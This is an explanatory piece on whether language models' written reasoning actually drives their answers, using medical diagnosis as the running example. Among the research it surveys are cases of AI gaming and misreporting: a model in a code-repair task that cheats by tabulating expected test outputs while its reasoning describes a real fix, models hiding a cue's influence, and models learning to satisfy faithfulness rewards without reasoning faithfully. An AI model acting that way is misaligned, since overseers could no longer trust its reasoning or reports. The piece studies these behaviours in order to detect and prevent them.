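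Du and colleagues also applied it to a hint test, in which a small reasoning model judged personal disputes with or without a cue that favoured one verdict. Without the cue, 58% of the responses had at least one consequential step, compared with only 15% with it. The steps that mentioned the cue were often no more consequential than the rest. Written reasoning can therefore mention a hint without affecting the answer.

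### Tests on medical questions

The medical results are mostly discouraging. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had commercial models answer 100 exam questions, then hid one reasoning step at a time and asked again. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), hiding a step changed the answer only about 10% of the time, and helped about as often as it hurt.

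In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions. They made clinically meaningful edits to the questions and the reasoning, such as reversing a symptom's severity or changing "has" to "has not". In 72.9% of cases, the edit changed neither the model's reasoning nor its answer. Accuracy also stayed the same when they corrupted the reasoning or left out the instruction to reason.

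Some of this is expected on multiple-choice exams, because strong models can often answer the questions without written steps. Hiding one step also has little effect if two others support the same conclusion. But it is a bad sign if the diagnosis stays the same when a key symptom is reversed, and it is worse if the reasoning doesn't reflect the change.

### Editing the stages of a chain

Staged prompting makes these tests easier because the intermediate text is already separate, so software can replace it. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models, using tasks in which the intermediate text determines the final answer by a fixed rule. In one task, the model marks each item of a grading rubric true or false and then gives the total score. If someone changes one of these marks, exactly one new score is correct.

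Before any edit, the models' answers usually agreed with their own rubrics and checklists, at least in the larger models. On three of the four tasks, the share of cases in which they agreed both before and after the edit was on average 18 to 23 percentage points lower than the share in which they agreed before it. For the largest model, Qwen3-235B, the size of the drop varied by task. When it graded chemistry answers, the share fell from 83% to 70%. When it predicted the output of computer code from a written trace, the share fell from 74% to 16%, probably because it could work out the output from the code without the trace.

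The models also followed edits that introduced an error more readily than edits that corrected one, which is a problem for a doctor who wants to fix a mistake. Some failures may have come from poor arithmetic rather than from ignoring the edit, since the models had to add up the rubric scores themselves.

A developer could run the same kind of test on the breathless woman's chain. Suppose she has mentioned her operation, her weeks in bed and her swollen left calf. The last call receives the transcript, the summary, the differential (clot, heart failure, pneumonia) and the gaps, including whether she takes blood-thinning tablets. Its output is the leading diagnosis, a recommended test and one question.

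| Edit | Expected if the chain is faithful | Expected if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the summary with one that has both legs swollen and no operation or bed rest | Heart failure moves to first place | A clot stays first, perhaps with the single swollen calf as a reason, although only the transcript still mentions it |
| Reorder the differential to put heart failure first and the clot last | The last call leads with heart failure and recommends an ultrasound of the heart | It leads with a clot and recommends a scan of the lung arteries |
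| Delete the gap list | It asks a different question, or none | It asks about blood-thinning tablets anyway |

For the first edit, the developer has to decide whether to run the differential call again. If the developer keeps the old differential, the last call receives a summary that points to heart failure and a ranking that points to a clot, so the result shows only which of the two has more influence. Rerunning every call after the summary shows the summary's total effect.

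The last call may also output that the summary mentions both legs but the patient mentioned only the left one, and keep the clot first. The output then takes the summary into account and openly corrects it, which is what a doctor would want. The developer should count such cases separately from those where the clot stays first and the output doesn't mention the conflict. A chain that followed every edit would get a perfect score on the test, but it would also carry every error in the summary into the final answer.

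Answers vary between runs, so the test needs a control. If the model puts heart failure first in 46 of 100 runs with the reordered differential, and in 6 of 100 with the unedited chain, the edit accounts for about 40 of the 46. The developer should also start from a wrong differential and correct it, because models may follow the two kinds of edit at different rates.

Deleting the gap list is the weakest of the three tests, since a capable model could generate the same question without it. Adding a gap that a model's questions would hardly ever cover, such as the name of the hospital that operated on her, would reveal more. If a question about it then appears in the reply, that question almost certainly came from the list.

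## Building chains whose steps carry the answer

If the last call in a chain receives only the outputs of earlier calls, the patient's words can influence the answer only through those outputs. But in AMIE's 2024 design, all three calls received the conversation, so the reply could draw on a remark that the first call's summary and differential diagnosis had left out.

Withholding the transcript from later calls removes this direct route. Let X be the transcript, C the text that the earlier calls pass on, and A the answer. If the last call receives only C, then I(X; A | C) = 0. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* calls this property completeness. The design guarantees it here, so there is no need to measure it.

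### What isolation does not guarantee

A chain can be complete, in that everything behind the answer passes through the written text, and still give a doctor nothing to check. Suppose the input to the summary call mentions that the breathless woman's son suspects a clot, and the call outputs "the findings suggest a clot". A later call then copies this conclusion and ranks a clot first.

In the last call, the model might also use little of its input and answer from general knowledge about breathless 68-year-olds. Within any call, it can still settle on an answer first and then write reasons for it. If the summary leaves out a finding, later calls can't recover it.

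Isolation therefore limits which text could have influenced an answer, but a developer still has to find out which parts of that text did.

### Subquestions in separate contexts

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested isolation on questions such as "Did LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members?" In its method, factored decomposition, the model splits the question into subquestions, such as how many members each band had. The model answers each one in a separate call that leaves out the original question. It then copies the answers into any subquestions that depend on them, and repeats the process until it has the answers it needs. In a last call, the model answers the original question, given all the subquestions and their answers.

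The researchers compared this with an ordinary chain of thought and with an intermediate method, in which the model writes the subquestions and answers in a single call. They used a model with the same base as Claude 1.3 and 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four sets. For the middle two rows, they adapted Anthropic's tests, which cut the reasoning short or insert mistakes into it. Higher scores in these rows mean that the answer depended more on the written reasoning.

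| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one call | Subquestions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to inserted mistakes | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy when the prompt contained a bias (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

The middle column helps separate the effect of the subquestion format from the effect of isolation. Most of the extra sensitivity to mistakes came with the format, but the resistance to bias came from isolation, since writing subquestions in one call made the bias worse. A call that receives only "How many members did Guster have?" can't be swayed by a user's suggested answer to the larger question.

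Isolation lowered accuracy by about four points compared with a chain of thought, but accuracy was still two points higher than when the model answered from worked examples without reasoning. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense alone. For example, it can't answer "How many members did the other band have?" in a separate call that doesn't identify the band. Radhakrishnan and colleagues added examples to their prompts to reduce such failures.

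In their last call, the model could still answer without using the subanswers, because a knowledgeable model can answer a trivia question from the question alone. Isolation suits diagnosis better because the question is easy to separate from the evidence. A developer can ask "What is the most likely diagnosis?" without attaching the patient's record.

### CausalCoT

Gjoreski (2026), in *Causal Chain of Thought*, isolates every step. The method, CausalCoT, splits a problem into small subquestions and arranges them in a directed acyclic graph, a diagram in which arrows run from each question to the questions that need its answer, and never form a loop. Each call receives one subquestion and only the answers it directly depends on. If aᵢ is the answer to subquestion qᵢ, and pa(i) stands for the subquestions it depends on, the probability of a full set of answers is

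P(a₁, …, aₙ) = Πᵢ P(aᵢ | qᵢ, a_pa(i)).

A medical version for the breathless woman might use five subquestions:

1. Has she recently had an operation or spent a long time in bed?
2. Is one leg swollen, or both?
3. Given the answers to 1 and 2, how likely is a clot in a leg vein?
4. Did the breathlessness start suddenly?
5. Given the answers to 3 and 4, how likely is a clot in the lung?

The calls for questions 1, 2 and 4 would need the transcript. The call for question 5 would receive only two short answers, so the swollen calf could affect it only through question 3. If a doctor changed the answer to question 2 from "one" to "both", the software would rerun only questions 3 and 5. Gjoreski reports that local corrections spread predictably like this.

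Across a range of reasoning benchmarks, CausalCoT's predictions were more sensitive to the intermediate steps than those of the strongest competing method, by 12 percentage points on average and by up to 21. Gjoreski describes its accuracy as competitive, which does not rule out some loss from isolation. The loss in the 2023 experiment suggests that developers should expect some drop in accuracy and measure it on their own task.

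The graph can also be wrong. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) notes that an error in one subquestion passes to every question downstream, and that a single wrong link where branches meet can corrupt the final answer. If the developer forgot the arrow from question 4 to question 5, the last call's context would not include the fact that the breathlessness was sudden, or any sign that something was missing.

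*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* links each step to a minimal set of earlier steps that, together with the original problem, are enough to derive it. A developer could use a similar rule to choose which earlier outputs each call receives, but this would also remove extra information that might have been used to detect a mistake in a later call.

### Letting a program compute the answer

Even an isolated model call can ignore the text it receives. Lyu and colleagues avoided this in 2023 with Faithful CoT, which *C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) describes as working by symbolic decomposition. The model translates the problem into steps that a program runs to calculate the answer, so the answer always follows from the written steps.

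This could work in diagnosis for the second breathless patient, who said that lying flat made no difference. The model would write down the starting probabilities and the chance of that reply under each diagnosis, and ordinary code would apply Bayes' rule, which puts a clot first with 0.51. If a doctor thinks that 0.2 is far too low for the chance of that reply under heart failure and changes it to 0.6, the code puts heart failure first with 0.41, followed by a clot with 0.37 and pneumonia with 0.22. A language model might have kept its old ranking, as many did when Somov and colleagues edited the models' rubrics and checklists.

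The program guarantees only the calculation done after the model has written the numbers. A model that had already settled on a clot could choose numbers that put a clot first, and the program would then calculate correctly from a post hoc rationalisation. Estimating each number in a separate call helps, because a call used only to estimate how often heart failure gets worse lying flat includes no conclusion about the patient that could bias the estimate.

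*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) applies a related idea to matching patients with clinical trials. Its system identifies the pivotal conditions behind each decision. For example, a patient may be ineligible because a trial accepts only stage IV cancer. The paper proves that if the pivotal conditions flip, the decision flips. The proof covers the decision rule, but someone still has to check that the system read the cancer's stage correctly. Trials publish explicit entry criteria, whereas most diagnoses depend on weighing uncertain findings.

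### Training a model to rely on its reasoning

Instead of restricting what a call receives, researchers can train the model to depend more on what it writes. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, used four kinds of training example:

- a question with correct reasoning and the correct answer;
- the same question with reasoning that leads to a different answer, followed by that answer;
- a question with a misleading cue added, but with the original reasoning and answer;
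- the original reasoning and answer with the question removed.

In the last three, training changed only how the model answered, so that it would not learn to write the altered reasoning. When the trained model writes its answer, the software also prevents the answer tokens from attending to the question. Across three models and four benchmarks, faithfulness scores averaged 37% higher in relative terms than with the strongest competing methods (about 55 instead of 40, for example), and accuracy remained competitive.

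This block is less strict than a separate call. The model computed its internal values for the reasoning tokens while it could still read the question, so those values may hold information that the words don't. Wang and colleagues also removed the question and had the model answer from the written reasoning alone, which is closer to an isolated call. Accuracy and faithfulness scores were both lower. Chains built from isolated calls may therefore score lower too, although the better-scoring version can pass information to the answer that a reader cannot inspect.

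*Faithfulness as Information Flow* modifies reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. In one task, the model did arithmetic with a professor's guess in the prompt, and the guess was right 75% of the time. In another, the model repaired computer code and could cheat by writing a table of the outputs the visible tests expected, while its reasoning described a genuine repair.

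The researchers tried four ways of weakening the direct route from prompt to answer during training. Two blocked either attention along that route or the learning signal that would strengthen it. A third let only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to changes in the model. The fourth disturbed the model's internal values for the prompt and trained it to work despite the disturbance. The interventions made cheating and other shortcuts more visible in the reasoning, and in some settings reduced the influence of wrong hints. All the trained models were small, with 1 to 12 billion parameters.

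### Training a model to be predictable

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model for reasoning that lets a second model, the simulator, predict what the first would do in a slightly different situation. In their main experiment, the trained model answers a question that contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and then answers it again without the cue. The simulator reads the first answer and its reasoning and predicts the second answer.

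If the prediction is wrong, the trained model rewrites its reasoning to say that the cue influenced it. The software accepts a rewrite only if the simulator then predicts correctly, and allows up to ten attempts. Training makes the faithful versions more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely. Admitting to every cue doesn't work, because a false admission would also mislead the simulator.

To score the result, Hase and Potts combine two rates:

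G-mean = √(share of cue-driven answers detected × share of other answers correctly cleared).

Training raised the monitor's score by 35 points, on a scale where a monitor that flagged every answer would score 0. Rewriting was five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone. Larger models were no more faithful before training, but they gained more from it.

The benefit was much smaller outside this setting. When the second question was a more general variation, such as asking for the least instead of the most, the simulator's accuracy rose by only 2 points. The improvement also did not extend to cues against an answer. In a clinic, a model trained this way might report that "my son thinks it's a clot" influenced it but leave out the influence of "my son says it can't be my heart".

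Hase and Potts don't penalise the model for following cues, so a trained model can defer to supposed professors as much as before, as long as its reasoning shows that it does.

### When a model learns to satisfy the measure

*SIFT* (2026) notes that researchers can only approximate faithfulness, for example with planted cues or expert review. Any training reward for faithfulness is therefore also approximate, and a model may learn to score higher on it without reasoning more faithfully.

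*CRoS* warns that using two of the standard intervention tests as rewards can make a model's reasoning worse. The first test cuts the reasoning short and checks whether the answer changes. Rewarding a change encourages less informative reasoning, because the model can earn the reward by holding back whatever would reveal the answer until the end. The second test inserts an error into the reasoning. Rewarding a changed answer there makes the model less likely to correct itself, because a model that repairs the error loses the reward. This would be dangerous in a diagnostic chain.

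Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat faithful reasoning as one case of self-consistency, in which a model's descriptions of its behaviour match the behaviour. Consistency alone has trivial solutions. A model that always diagnosed a clot, and always said that it would, would be perfectly consistent. They recommend training for accuracy at the same time:

maximise 𝓛(θ) + λ E[φ],

where 𝓛 measures performance on the task, φ measures consistency, and λ sets the balance. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more sycophantic.

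A measure of faithfulness can even rank models in the wrong order. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four other models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4% of the time and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 54.3% of the time. But one measure of necessity, which compares a model's answer probabilities with and without access to its reasoning, ranked the DeepSeek model as more faithful. Researchers who train a model on one measure should therefore test it on a different one, preferably with cues absent from its training.

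### Models as judges of reasoning steps

A developer could have a second model check every step of a chain. Mittal and Arike tested three possible judges on 450 mathematical solutions in which people had approved every step. They replaced one step in each solution with a plausible version that did not follow. In one test, the judge received that step and the ones before it, and in another it received the whole solution and had to find the faulty step.

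| Judge | Flagged the faulty step | Flagged the original, sound step | Flagged the faulty solution | Flagged the original, sound solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% |

The high detection rates came with many false alarms. If one solution in ten contained a faulty step, o4-mini would flag about 46 of every 100 solutions, and only about 9 of those would contain a faulty step. The judges also named the exact faulty step in only 56–68% of cases. They were more selective when they judged one step at a time. This suits a chain of calls, because the software can give the judge a single output along with the inputs behind it.

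Missing steps were harder to detect. After Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps from the middle of each solution, the judges' average completeness scores were still around 3 out of 4. GPT-4.1, one of the three judges, also produced the reference scores, but for those it was also given the full solution and the deleted steps.

Sun, Zuo and colleagues' *FACT-E* (2026) addresses a related bias, in which models often confidently approve reasoning that sounds coherent even when one step does not follow from the last. The method splits the reasoning after each step and scores how well the second part follows from the first. It also makes controlled changes to the text to separate real dependence between steps from the judge's general bias toward fluent prose, since a score that stays as high when the argument is damaged does not reflect the logic.

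The judges in *C²-Faith* date from 2025, and current models may be considerably better. But even an excellent judge of logic can establish only that the steps support the answer. Testing whether the steps produced the answer requires experiments that change the steps.

### A design for the breathlessness case

These methods fit together in a chain for the 68-year-old woman, once she has mentioned her operation, her weeks in bed and her swollen left calf:

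| Stage | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Extract | The transcript, with numbered lines | Findings present, absent and not asked about, each with its line number if it has one; other people's opinions in a separate field; no diagnoses |
| 2. Propose | The findings | Possible diagnoses, without a ranking |
| 3. Estimate | One diagnosis and one finding in each call | How often patients with that diagnosis have that finding |
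| 4. Rank (ordinary code) | The previous probabilities and the new estimates | The differential |
| 5. Find gaps | The findings and the differential | The next questions |
| 6. Reply | The differential, the questions and the urgency rating | A message to the patient |

A separate model call reads the full transcript and rates the urgency. It can trigger advice to call an ambulance at once, but it can't change the differential diagnosis. Safety is a good reason to allow this one bypass of the other stages, provided the software records each use.

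With invented estimates, stage 4 would update her earlier differential like this:

| | Heart failure | Clot in the lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Chance of a recent operation and bed rest | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Chance of one swollen calf | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Probability after | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

The operation and the bed rest count as one finding because they overlap. The son's opinion stays out of the calculation, since he probably bases it on the same facts, but the doctor can still read it. The result also depends on the assumption that, among patients with the same diagnosis, the operation doesn't make a swollen calf more likely. That is doubtful, so the doctor should not take the 0.90 literally.

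For each call, the software logs the exact input and output, the model version and any failed file request. It also logs the calculation in stage 4. The six estimates can run at the same time, so the patient waits for five rounds of calls instead of ten.

A replacement test is most needed for the reply call, because the model writing the reply, unlike code, can ignore its inputs. The developer would reorder the differential and check whether the message changes to match. A second test would change a finding from stage 1 and rerun the later stages.

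The same calculation shows which finding a person should check first. Removing either the operation or the calf finding would still leave a clot in first place. But if stage 1 had written "both legs swollen", and stage 3 had put the chance of that at 0.5 with heart failure, 0.1 with a clot and 0.05 with pneumonia, heart failure would lead with 0.60, ahead of a clot with 0.36. The software should therefore show the doctor the transcript line about her calf next to the finding that stage 1 took from it. Brodeur and colleagues doubted that simply showing doctors a model's reasoning would improve diagnosis, and one line that could reverse the ranking is easier to check than all of that reasoning.

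If stage 1 misses a finding, the logs of the later stages won't show it. When the conversation is short, the doctor should read all of it. When it is longer, a different model could repeat the extraction, and the software could show the doctor every disagreement. Both models may still miss the same line, and the transcript contains only what the patient chose to type, so somebody also has to examine her leg.
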